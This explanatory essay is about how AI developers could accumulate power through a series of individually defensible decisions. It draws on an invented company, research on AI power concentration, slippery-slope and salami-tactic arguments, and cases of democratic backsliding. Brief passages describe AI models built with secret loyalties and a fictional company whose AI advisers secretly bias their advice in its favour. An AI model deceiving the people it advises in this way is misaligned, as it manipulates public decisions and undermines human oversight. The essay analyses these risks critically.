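# How AI developers can accumulate power through individually defensible decisions

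## What does it mean to gain power through defensible decisions?

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies can gain power slowly, through a series of business and safety decisions that each have a good reason behind them. No single decision looks like a bid for control, but eventually the people who could once have stopped the company may no longer be able to. Worries about developers' power often focus instead on somebody seizing control, such as a chief executive who turns the company's systems against a government.

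An invented company shows how this can happen. At the start a nonprofit board controls it and can dismiss its chief executive.

1. In the first year the company needs billions of dollars for data centres, and investors will not pay while a nonprofit can overrule them. The board agrees to convert the company into a for-profit one with a public purpose in its charter, and keeps the right to appoint two of the seven directors. Without the money the research would stop and less careful rivals would lead.
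2. In the second year the company rewrites a promise. It had pledged to halt the training of any model that crossed a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. No rival had pledged the same. It now promises only to consider a halt in the light of what rivals are doing, because stopping alone would cost it the lead and leave the danger where it was.
3. In the third year its new model proves very good at breaking into computer systems. The company keeps the full version for its own staff and a few partners, since a general release would arm criminals.
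4. In the fourth year thieves copy some of the company's files. Managers limit each employee to the information that his or her own project needs, and end outside researchers' access to unreleased models. Many security advisers would recommend the same.

Suppose the chief executive wants to train a model well past the old threshold and use it inside the company. Before the first decision, the nonprofit board could have dismissed the chief executive, the pledge would have required a halt, outside researchers might have found the danger in testing, and employees in every department would have heard about the plan. Four years later, the other five directors can outvote the nonprofit's two, the policy permits the training, outside researchers cannot examine the model, and most of the staff do not know it exists. The company can therefore do something it could not do before, although nobody decided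 that it should be able to. Those five directors could still refuse, and a legislature could still act.

### Power, checks and defensible decisions

In this example, power means the ability to act on matters that affect others without needing their consent and without their being able to stop or reverse the act. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts a broader definition from the sociologist Max Weber, in which power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. The narrower definition is more practical because an observer can compare who was able to stop a given act four years ago with who is able to stop it today.

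Each entry on such a list is a check, meaning a person, rule or body that can stop, delay or reverse a decision, or hold its makers accountable. External checks, those outside the company, include courts, regulators, competitors, journalists and customers who can leave. Internal checks include the board, a trust with voting rights, a binding policy and the staff. Checks vary greatly in strength; for example, a court can forbid an act, while a journalist can only make it embarrassing.

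One internal check is the board of directors, the small group that legally oversees a company, appoints and can dismiss its chief executive, and approves its largest decisions. Another is public benefit corporation status, which requires a for-profit company's directors to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, whereas directors of an ordinary company answer mainly to shareholders. A third is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Developers write their own frameworks, so they can usually change them.

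Staff can check a leader's power, largely regardless of their formal rights, because large projects need many people and people can refuse to take part. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders of such projects have to persuade their workers that the work is good or at least acceptable. If AI systems did the work, leaders would not need to persuade anyone. Stead and Hobbs extend the point to boards and senior executives, whose support company leaders have so far needed. So a developer that automates its own office work to save money may weaken an internal check without having considered that effect.

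A defensible decision is one that an informed outsider could accept as reasonable, judging it alone and by what was known at the time. It need not be the best option available, and other informed outsiders may oppose it. Hiding a failed safety test from a regulator is not defensible, however good the company's reasons for wanting to release the model, because an outsider who knew the facts would not accept the concealment.

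### Three conditions

An AI developer gains power through defensible decisions when each decision has a reasonable defence, the decisions together weaken the checks on the developer, and the result is hard to reverse.

If the first condition fails, the case is one of ordinary misconduct, and existing law and journalism have long experience with that. The second condition concerns the total. A company might loosen one check and strengthen another, for instance by giving up a nonprofit's veto while accepting a regulator's inspectors, and the sum could come out either way. (Why a series can weaken what no single step appears to threaten is a separate question, which turns largely on the starting point against which people judge each step.)

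The four invented decisions differ in how easily they could be reversed. The company's leaders could restore its old pledge in an afternoon, but to restore the nonprofit's control they would have to buy out investors who had paid for shares on the new terms. Stead and Hobbs use a much stricter standard for what they call extreme concentration, in which AI lets a few actors disempower a majority of people in a self-reinforcing order "that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Two of the mechanisms they list apply readily to a company: a self-reinforcing lead in capability that grows until no rival can challenge it, and a society's dependence on systems for which alternatives have disappeared.

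The last two conditions also guard against treating size as proof of danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration of power does not establish that a catastrophe will happen, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Similarly, anyone who accuses a developer of having escaped its checks has to name those checks and show what happened to them.

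### Intent

None of the three conditions involves motive. In a large company, different people make the decisions, often years apart, and each may be honestly trying to solve the problem in front of them. Conviction can lead people to accumulate power, just as ambition can. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, selection favours company leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and those leaders will probably see enormous personal reward in continuing to develop it, even if that is risky for the world. They may be sincere when they say their company has to stay ahead.

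An outside observer would struggle to tell a schemer from a sincere leader, because both would take the same steps. A chief executive who wanted to be rid of the nonprofit board would do better to hide that aim and wait for a funding round that supplied a respectable reason. The decisions therefore fit both accounts almost equally well, and should barely change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer starts with a one-in-three suspicion that the leader is seeking power, and that a power-seeker would take these four steps 1.2 times as often as a sincere leader would. The odds move from 1:2 to 1.2:2, and the suspicion rises from 33 per cent to about 38. The options that the leader turned down would be more informative. If another investor had offered the same money and left the board's veto alone, the leader's choice between the two offers would be much better evidence of motive than the decision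 to raise money.

Developers can accumulate power without intending to, but some may intend it. In December 2025, the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar whether deliberate bad actors were more worrying than structural forces. Hadshar was unsure how clean the distinction was. Pressed to choose, she agreed that powerful, strategic actors were the greater worry, and thought we should probably expect a world with such actors. If she is right, some of the people who take defensible steps will know where those steps lead, and outsiders will seldom be able to tell which ones.

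### Neighbouring ideas

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, considers how a small group could use AI to seize power suddenly. 80,000 Hours describes several ways this might happen: officials have military AI systems trained to obey them personally, a company's leaders build models with secret loyalties that survive into later generations, or an attacker hacks many military systems at once. Such plans depend on secrecy because they contain steps that nobody could defend in public.

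Coups also have a decisive moment, and they succeed when the people who could intervene fail to coordinate in time. Ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup, according to figures 80,000 Hours cites. Opponents of a slow accumulation of power have years to organise but no obvious day to act. Slow accumulation can also prepare the way for a coup. Hadshar notes that restricting access to dangerous models could be very good because it lowers the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that if companies or governments do it badly, only a few executives or officials will have the most powerful capabilities. The invented company's third decision could have either effect.

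Ordinary commercial growth usually meets the first condition but not the second. A developer that triples its sales with a better product gains money and influence, but its customers can still leave and its regulators can still inspect it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, acknowledges that scale can support innovation and spread advanced capabilities widely. It finds concentrated power most troubling where the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate terms, change providers or obtain a review. People must be able to do these things in practice, and the existence of a rival product may not be enough. A hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around one developer's model could buy from a competitor, but switching might take a year of work. Once customers are this dependent, growth can turn into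 the pattern even if the company's conduct has not changed.

A third related problem is the loss of human influence to AI systems themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. People have leverage as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, as well as through their votes. As AI replaces them in these roles, that leverage disappears, and any firm or government that holds back is at a competitive disadvantage. Like the accumulation of power described here, this process requires no coordinated power-seeking and happens through choices that look sensible to those who make them. But in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a great deal of power passes from humans in general to AI systems, whereas in the example of the invented company, a human chief executive gains more room to act. Both can happen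 together, because companies that profit from replacing workers may use the profits to influence the state, weakening its ability to check them.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, which happens in one abrupt event, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares the accumulative kind to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total is not. Corporate decisions can add up in the same way, but they accumulate power, whereas Kasirzadeh describes accumulating harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability. A defensible decision may do no harm at all when a company makes it, and may do real good, as keeping a hacking tool from criminals does. A series of such decisions can also end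 without a collapse, leaving a prosperous company that nobody is able to overrule.

Gradual accounts share a weakness that Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, identifies in both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh. Their feedback loops only reinforce the danger, so society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". Real societies contain movements, counter-movements and open conflict, any of which can stop or reverse a trend. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. This explains why resistance might fail, but does not show that it would. The objection also applies to companies. Removing a nonprofit's veto might provoke a lawsuit, a new law or a walkout that leaves the company with more checks than it had. Judging whether the second condition holds therefore means examining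 each case, including the reactions to the decision.

### Three routes to extreme concentration

Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours covers the extreme case, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. She identifies three routes to this outcome and expects them to work in combination.

Power grabs, in which someone uses AI to take control of an existing institution, are the most sudden of them. But they can also happen slowly, as when an elected leader erodes a democracy step by step. Hadshar calls the line between such backsliding and an "executive coup" blurry and political.

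Economic forces mostly work gradually. As AI takes over jobs, governments start to get their revenue from AI companies and have less self-interested reason to look after citizens. This process could speed up sharply if AI systems began improving AI systems in a runaway loop and one company then earned more than whole countries.

Damage to public understanding, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference, is also mostly gradual. It includes deliberate persuasion campaigns, but it can also happen without anyone intending it, through AI advisers slightly biased towards their makers, events that move too fast to follow, or company secrecy meant to protect sensitive information. The invented company's fourth decision is an example of such secrecy.

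The same article combines these routes in a scenario that Hadshar presents as fictional and very stylised. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Because it fears China, the US government places all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict collapse if he does, and he drops the idea. By 2035 the executives could seize the council but don't need to, because their systems draft most proposals and filter what everyone else reads.

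Much of this would pass the test of defensibility. An informed outsider could accept a national project in response to a foreign rival, or a president's deference to the best forecasts available. But Apex's systems also secretly bias their advice in Apex's favour, which would not pass, and the later part of the story depends heavily on it. The defensible steps put the company in a position where hidden manipulation could work, but they do not produce the ending by themselves.

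Hadshar does not treat that ending as certain. There may be no runaway improvement, more companies may reach the frontier, and nearly everyone, including most people who are powerful today, has an interest in preventing that outcome. She also told Qureshi that if AI stopped at its level of late 2025, she would worry only about moderate concentration, of a kind that has happened before. Even without the more extreme outcome, a developer can free itself from its board and its own promises through defensible decisions while remaining one large company among several.

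## How can steps that each look sound lead to a bad result?

A simple argument suggests that they cannot. Suppose a fixed measure, V, gives every state of affairs a score, and each decision in a series raises the score. For a series of three steps, the overall change is

V(end) − V(start) = [V(1) − V(start)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + [V(end) − V(2)].

The intermediate scores cancel out, so the total change is the sum of the gains from each step. If every gain is positive, the total is positive too, however many steps there are. So if each of a company's decisions made things better, the decisions as a whole did too. Someone who dislikes the result must have misjudged a step or be using a different measure.

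The arithmetic is correct, so steps that each look sound can end badly only if at least one of its five premises is false. The premises are that people compare each step with the state that actually precedes it, that they notice every loss, that V stays the same throughout, that V includes everyone affected, and that nothing else lowers the score between steps. A decision can be defensible even when one of these premises is false.

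### Outdated baselines

The baseline is the situation people compare a decision with when they judge it. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what can happen when the baseline is out of date.

Suppose a company has six independent checks, each of which catches a bad decision half the time. A bad decision gets through only if all six miss it, which happens 1 time in 64, or 1.6 per cent of the time. We can count each percentage point of bad decisions that get through as one point of harm to the company. Five managers each propose removing a different check, and each removal would save time and money worth 5 points.

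Each proposal looks good compared with the original six checks. Removing one check raises the share of bad decisions that get through from 1.6 to 3.1 per cent, a loss of 1.6 points against a gain of 5, so the board approves all five proposals. Together they leave the company with a single check, and 50 per cent of bad decisions get through. The total loss is 48 points, against a gain of 25.

If the board had taken the proposals one at a time and updated the baseline after each, it would have seen the costs in the last column:

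| Proposal | Checks left if all so far go ahead | Bad decisions that get through | Cost compared with the start | Cost compared with the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.1% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.3% | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 12.5% | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 25% | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 1.6 | 25 |

It would have accepted the first two proposals and refused the third, which loses 6.3 points for a benefit of 5. The last column adds up to the true loss of 48 points, while the column before it adds up to only 8, because each check matters more once others are gone.

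Even a careful board can make this mistake. Five departments might submit their proposals in the same month, or each manager might say that plenty of other checks remain, relying on a count that may be out of date.

These figures hold only if the checks are independent. If the six checks are reviewers who all read the same memo and make the same mistakes, half of the bad decisions get through whether there are six reviewers or one, so the company loses nothing by removing five. Partial overlap is more realistic. Suppose half of all bad decisions are obvious and each check catches 90 per cent of them, while the other half are subtle and each check catches only 10 per cent. Each check still catches half on average, but six of them now let 27 per cent through. Removing five raises that to 50 per cent, a loss of 23 points, which is slightly less than the 25 gained. Critics who count lost checks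 as if they were independent may therefore exaggerate the damage.

A board may also underestimate the effect of removing a check, because some checks rely on others. If the board and a regulator learn about dangers only from outside testers, ending the testers' access disables three of the six checks at once. The share of bad decisions getting through rises by about 11 percentage points, from 1.6 to 12.5 per cent. A board that assumed the checks were independent would have expected a rise of only 1.6 points.

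### Differences too small to notice

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man attached to an electrical device with 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so moving up always seems worthwhile. But he can feel the difference between distant ones, and the highest are excruciating. White (2017) notes that at setting 1,000 the man would return the whole $10 million to have the device turned off.

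The man prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. No measure V can represent these preferences, because V(1,000) would have to be both higher and lower than V(0). Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences can be rational or whether the man has made a mistake. If he has, he counted the harm from each step as zero. He would give up $10 million to undo all thousand steps, so on average each step did him at least $10,000 worth of harm, which is as much as he was paid for it.

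The self-torturer would do better to compare settings that are further apart. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) points out that his preferences are consistent at a large scale. If he prefers setting 0 to setting 500, and setting 500 to setting 1,000, he will prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000. The same applies to a company that gives outside testers thirty days with its first model and one day less with each later one. Nobody who compares a release with the one before will see much to object to, but twenty releases after the first, the testers have ten days.

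### Changing standards

If people's standards change along the way, each decision can be an improvement by the standards they hold when they make it, yet the decisions together can leave them worse off by the standards they started with. Suppose a director thinks one unit of oversight is worth 3 points. She approves a decision that gives up one unit for revenue worth 4 points, a gain of 1. After a year of working with less oversight, she values a unit at only 1 point, and she approves giving up another unit for revenue worth 1.5 points, a gain of 0.5 by her new standard. By her original standard, the second decision lost 1.5 points, so the two together left the company half a point worse off.

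The director will probably approve of both decisions in hindsight, because she will judge them by her new standard. She may be right to, since people also change their standards because they learn something, and a year without incidents is some evidence that the company had more oversight than it needed. However, it is weak evidence if the oversight was meant to prevent something that happens once in twenty years. To judge whether she has learned something or merely got used to the situation, an outsider would need to know what she saw that year that would have persuaded her at the beginning.

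Standards can also change without anybody changing their mind, if the directors who held the old ones leave.

### Costs to people who do not decide

In *The tyranny of small decisions*, the economist Alfred Kahn (1966) describes how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway. The trains ran in all weathers, but in good weather many people drove, flew or took the bus, and the railway couldn't earn enough to keep going. The travellers might have chosen to keep the railway if anyone had asked them, but each of them only decided how to make one journey at a time. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn makes the general point that a hundred consumers' small choices can add up to a large decision that the same people might have voted against.

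The people whose choices closed the railway also lost it, but almost all the harm from any single choice fell on others. Suppose a town has 100 residents. Each one who drives gains $5 and weakens the railway, which costs the town $10, or 10 cents per resident. Driving is clearly the better choice for each of them. But if everyone drives, each resident gains $5 and loses $10.

Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, extended the idea to environmental problems such as the loss of farmland and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades. He argued that in such cases many small decisions add up to a big one, and no higher authority considers the central question.

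Customers of AI developers could be in the same position as Ithaca's travellers. Each business that chooses the leading developer gets the best product and does very little harm to the developer's rivals, but if thousands do the same, they may eventually have no other developer to choose. A developer's directors can overlook harm more directly, by counting only the effects on the company. If a decision benefits the company by 5 points and harms the public by 8, the directors can honestly record a gain, and can do so again for every similar decision.

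### Alternatives that get worse

In a race, a company can choose the best available option every time and still end up worse off than it began. Suppose two developers each test a new model for dangers, and each gets 10 points. If only one cuts its testing, it gets 12 points and the other falls to 4. If both cut, each gets 6. A developer whose rival has already cut must choose between 4 and 6, so it cuts too. That decision gains it 2 points, but it had already lost 6 when its rival cut, and a list of its own decisions would leave out that loss.

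Neither developer has to be greedy for this to happen. A developer that expects its rival to cut testing faces the same choice between 4 and 6, and if it acts on that expectation, it gives its rival a reason to cut too. Both can then repeat the process from eight weeks, and again from six. Each time, both can truthfully say that holding back alone would have been worse. But this defence is only as good as the evidence about the rival, because if the rival would have kept testing, the developer that cut first started the race.

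### Salami tactics

These failures can all happen by accident, but people can also exploit them deliberately. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

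Schelling calls this "salami tactics". In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) traces the term back to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have defeated his rivals by inciting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, like slices of salami.

The tactic works because most commitments don't specify exactly what will trigger a response. No government would start a war because a few drunken soldiers had wandered over its border, but nobody knows how large an intrusion it would tolerate. An adversary can therefore test the limit with a small intrusion. If it meets resistance, it can call the intrusion an accident. Otherwise it can continue, and the intrusion becomes a precedent for a larger one.

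Suppose a country values a territory at 100 points, and an adversary takes 5 points' worth of it at a time. The country loses 10 points whenever it resists. If it judges each intrusion separately, it will never resist, and it will lose the whole territory in twenty steps. If resisting the first intrusion would have deterred the rest, the country could have kept the territory and lost only 10 points. A developer's promise to halt training until its safeguards are "adequate" can be eroded in the same way, because "adequate" is vague enough to be reinterpreted a little at a time. Outsiders who could object have to decide whether each small change is worth a fight.

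Salami tactics do not always work. Schelling thought the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time without realising American patience had a limit. He suggested that a country that can't respond to every small violation might still discourage them by occasionally reacting when it doesn't have to. According to Maass, the tactics appeal most when, among other things, retaliation would be damaging, the gains are unlikely to be reversed, and the aggressor can calm fears about what it will take next.

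### How one decision makes another more likely

In salami tactics, the same actor takes every step. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, focuses more on cases where different people take the first and last steps. He defines a slippery slope as a situation where decision A, which you might find appealing, makes it materially more likely that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. He identifies several ways this can happen.

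One decision can lower the cost of a later one. Imagine that 20 per cent of voters oppose police cameras on streets, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 per cent want cameras with it. In each of the last two groups, 30 per cent think that cameras of any kind cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42 per cent of the vote and fails. A proposal for plain cameras gets 56 per cent and passes. Once the city has bought the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60 per cent. The voters who wanted only plain cameras helped bring about the result they liked least. Similarly, a developer that builds a system for vetting customers to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals could later use it to exclude competitors at almost no extra cost.

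Some people prefer either extreme to the middle. Suppose, as in Volokh's example, that marijuana is legal and changing the law needs 55 per cent support. A strictly enforced ban would get 50 per cent and fail, but a weakly enforced ban gets 60 per cent and passes. A later vote for strict enforcement also gets 60 per cent, because a fifth of the voters opposed any ban but think a ban that people openly ignore is worse than a strict one. Each step had at least 60 per cent support, yet only half the voters prefer the strict ban to legal marijuana. Every voter's preferences are consistent and stay the same throughout. The sum-of-gains argument fails here because a group of voters, unlike a single consistent person, may have no measure V.

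People's attitudes may change because A exists. Most of us lack the time to study every policy, so we often take a policy's legality as a sign that it is right. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court allowed the police to record, without a warrant, the telephone numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated tracking people's emails and web browsing twenty-two years later, most people on both sides assumed that the ruling had been correct. They had largely forgotten that the court relied partly on telephone users knowing that the company kept such records, a reason that did not apply to the internet. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest when people trust the institution and find the subject complicated. A more extreme proposal can also look moderate once A is normal, and people may credit A with improvements that had other causes.

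Small changes attract little opposition. Voters leave them to experts, and people who object risk looking petty or extreme. Journalists are less interested in a later step in a sequence than in something new.

One decision can change who has power over the next. Volokh supposes that half of all voters own guns, and that 20 per cent of owners and 75 per cent of non-owners want to ban handguns. A ban would get 47.5 per cent of the vote. A safety-training requirement then makes guns harder to buy, and over the years the share of voters who own guns falls to 40 per cent. A ban would now get 53 per cent, although support within each group hasn't changed. Similarly, if the employees who most dislike a company's decision resign over it, the next one will meet less resistance.

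Finally, a victory can make a movement look stronger than people had thought. Legislators don't know how much opposing a lobby will hurt them politically, so they judge by the lobby's recent results. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, supporters declared that the National Rifle Association no longer controlled Congress and looked forward to further controls on guns.

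### When is a slippery-slope argument sound?

A slippery-slope argument is a fallacy when it treats the last step as inevitable, or gives no reason why the first step would make the last more likely. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* explains that saying A "leads to" B should mean only that A raises the probability of B, which may remain unlikely. In some conditions, the first step doesn't make the last more likely. If 30 per cent of voters want no cameras, 40 per cent want plain cameras and 30 per cent want cameras with face recognition, and both outer groups prefer plain cameras to each other's first choice, then the moderates can vote with the supporters of face recognition to install cameras and with the opponents of cameras to block face recognition.

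A common reply to these arguments is that people can always draw a line between A and B. Volokh answers that the line helps only if other people will draw it there. Another reply is that if we can stop now, we will be able to stop later. He objects that the people deciding later may not be the same people. This objection is especially strong when the early steps remove checks, because those who expect to stop the process later may no longer be able to.

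Even when a slippery slope is real, the first step may be worth the risk. Suppose step A brings 5 points of benefit and a later outcome B would do 100 points of harm. If A raises the probability of B from 10 to 12 per cent, it adds 2 points of expected harm and is still worth taking. If A raises the probability to 20 per cent, it adds 10 points and is a mistake. Refusing A can also make B more likely, for instance if it angers a public that wants something done. A can also be safer when there is a firm barrier to B. Volokh notes in Reason's *Slippery Slope June* that he wrote about gun registration leading to confiscation before the Supreme Court ruled in *D.C. v. Heller* (2008) that confiscation was unconstitutional, although he adds that the court could overrule that decision.

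A sound argument that one decision led to another needs a specific mechanism and evidence that it operated. For a developer, the evidence might be a proposal that its board rejected before the first decision and accepted afterwards, or minutes in which directors cite the earlier decision as their reason for the later one. A comparison with other companies would also help. If companies that never took the first step still took the last one, the first step probably made little difference.

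The order of events alone is much weaker evidence that one step led to another. Gun confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia. Volokh thinks registration probably made it easier, but he concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped cause confiscation. He called for case studies, including some of places where a slippery slope looked plausible but the later step never followed.

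## What do studies of governments and organisations show about gradual change?

Political scientists have written many case studies of the kind Volokh asked for. Most are about elected leaders who weaken courts, legislatures and the press through a series of legal changes, and some cover countries where the process stalled or reversed. Sociologists and psychologists have looked for similar processes inside organisations, but they have less evidence.

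### Elected leaders who weaken their checks

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) reports that a gradual process it calls executive aggrandizement has become more common. An elected executive weakens the checks on its power one by one, through changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge what it wants. Each change is either put to some kind of vote or legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the people. Executive coups, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once, have become rarer. Five democracies had one in the 1990s, but only Niger did between 2000 and 2013.

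Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won Turkey's 2002 election, and parliament passed more than 500 laws in his first two years in office. In 2004 the government revised the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. In a 2010 referendum, voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control of the board that disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges lost their posts.

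Bermeo gives several reasons why opponents struggle to stop this. Changes to electoral districts or voter registration are too technical to draw mass protests. Attacks on courts and newspapers are easier to explain, but the government can portray the judges and journalists who protest as special interests. The old institutions may also be hard to defend. Some of Turkey's reforms curbed military and civilian elites who were not very democratic themselves. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa's three elected predecessors had all lost office early, and he weakened the institutions that had helped to remove them partly to protect himself.

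Legality is a lower standard than defensibility. An informed outsider could accept a new way of choosing judges, but would hardly accept prosecuting journalists for raising awkward subjects. Many cases of executive aggrandizement therefore include steps that would not count as defensible.

Varol (2015) describes similar methods as "stealth authoritarianism", in which rulers use the ordinary legal tools of a democracy for anti-democratic ends. A ruler who would once have jailed a critic for his opinions now sues him for libel or has him prosecuted for tax evasion. Democracies also have libel and tax laws, so foreign governments find it awkward to object. Varol concludes that existing methods of promoting democracy abroad are of limited use against such rulers.

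### Hungary from 2010 to 2014

Hungary is the best-documented example of lawful changes that cause harm in combination. Scheppele's *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* describes what Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party did after it returned to power.

1. In the 2010 election Fidesz won 53 per cent of the vote, which the existing electoral law turned into 67 per cent of the seats. Two-thirds of Hungary's single-chamber parliament could change anything in the constitution.
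2. Within a year the government amended the constitution 12 times. It took control of nominations to the Constitutional Court, halved the size of parliament, and deleted a clause that required a four-fifths majority to agree on how to write a new constitution.
3. In 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution with the votes of the governing party alone. Dozens of "cardinal laws" followed, which later parliaments could change only with a two-thirds majority.
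4. The government reorganised the courts, the central bank, the election commission and the bodies that supervise the media. Many officials lost their posts before their terms ended, and their replacements, whom Fidesz backed, got longer terms.
5. In 2014 Hungary held its first election under new rules. Fidesz won about 45 per cent of the vote, eight points less than before, and kept two-thirds of the seats.

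Most parts of Hungary's new system resembled respectable rules in other countries. The new electoral districts, for instance, varied in size by up to 25 per cent, as German law also permits. In Germany this does little harm, because half the members of parliament come from party lists and those seats are allocated to restore proportionality. Hungary combined the German rule with an Italian one that gives extra seats to the winner, and ended up with one of the most disproportionate systems in Europe.

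In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate: Why governance checklists do not work* (2013), Scheppele calls such a creation a "Frankenstate". Someone using a checklist can confirm that a country has a constitutional court, regular elections and a bill of rights, but miss what happens when one party has shaped all of them.

The Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional experts, reviewed Hungary's new constitution in 2011. It criticised the process for its haste, secrecy and lack of dialogue with the opposition, but made only gentle suggestions about most of the content. Hungarians had previously been able to challenge a law before the Constitutional Court without showing that it affected them personally. The commission regretted the loss of this right but could not insist on it, because no other country in Europe had it. The commission was in effect comparing Hungary with other countries,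 but the loss was visible only in comparison with Hungary a year earlier. The loss also mattered more in Hungary than it might have elsewhere. Scheppele points out in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy* that a country with a single-chamber parliament, such as Hungary, relies mainly on its courts to separate powers.

Some lawyers are less critical of the document. Jakab and Sonnevend (2013), in *Continuity with Deficiencies*, stress how much it kept from the previous democratic constitution. But they also warn of a constitutional crisis whenever a government lacks the majority needed to amend it. Because of the cardinal laws, a successor with 55 per cent of the seats could form a government and still be unable to undo much of what Fidesz had done.

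Fidesz replaced the constitution in only a year, so slowness cannot explain why its content drew so little criticism. The number of changes and the precedents for them are a better explanation. Poland's Law and Justice party, by comparison, won power in 2015 without enough seats to amend the constitution. It instead passed laws that conflicted with the constitution, and had much more trouble with international bodies.

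Some checks are clear enough that people notice an attempt to remove them, but their opposition may only delay the removal. Venezuela's 1999 constitution, introduced under Hugo Chávez, abolished the Senate and strengthened the presidency, and Scheppele finds that foreign critics objected mostly to his ideology. They became much more vocal in 2007, when he tried to abolish presidential term limits, which constitutional experts almost universally defend. Venezuelans narrowly rejected the proposal. Two years later he put it to them again, this time abolishing the limits for legislators, governors and local officials as well, and it passed.

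### A model in which the check makes no mistakes

The boards in earlier examples went wrong because they used an old baseline or overlooked small losses. *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a court that makes neither mistake. In the model, the court foresees everything the executive will do and still gives up all its control.

The model has two players, an executive and a court. The executive's authority over some area of policy is a number between 0 (none) and 1 (complete), and the game repeats without end. In each period:

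- Chance determines how serious the circumstances are, and both players see the result.
- The executive claims a level of authority.
- The court accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the executive's authority rises to that level and no later court can take it back. If it rejects, authority stays where it was for ever.

The executive always wants more authority. The court has an ideal level, κ, which a war or disaster raises by an amount θ. If the executive has authority y, the court's payoff is

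−(y − κ − θ)².

The further authority is from what the court thinks right in the circumstances, in either direction, the worse off the court is.

In an invented example, the court thinks 0.3 is the right level in ordinary years, the executive already has 0.4, and in a quiet year the executive claims 0.41. Accepting the claim would raise the court's annual loss from 0.0100 to 0.0121. If the court cares half as much about each year as about the year before, accepting would add 0.0042 to its total loss.

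Rejecting the claim would fix the executive's authority at 0.4 even in a catastrophe. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an emergency so severe (θ = 2) that the court would want the executive to have complete authority. Being able to grant it then would be worth about 1.4 to the court, even though the executive would keep it afterwards. A 1 per cent chance of gaining that 1.4 next year is worth 0.007 today. This is more than 0.0042, so the court accepts. It would refuse a claim much above 0.42, but the executive knows this and asks for less. The next year, the same reasoning applies, starting from 0.41.

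Howell and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of their model, the executive's authority approaches its maximum in the long run. The executive can always find a claim so small that the court loses less by accepting it than it gains by keeping its options open, however small that gain is.

The result depends on the assumptions that the court cannot withdraw authority it has granted, and that there is some chance of an emergency in which it would want the executive to have full authority. The executive's cunning matters less. If the court itself set the level of authority in each period, it would still eventually grant full authority in an emergency and be unable to take it back, though this would probably take longer. The long-run result is therefore not very surprising. It is more surprising that a court that understands this process would consent to every increase.

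The result still holds under some changes to the rules. If a rejection only rules out claims as large as the one rejected, the court will still accept some expansion whatever the circumstances. However, Howell and colleagues can then show that the executive ends up with all the power only if it is very patient or very impatient. An executive who expects a rival to inherit its powers may hold back, but only if it is more likely than not to lose office. The court allows more expansion when conditions are more volatile.

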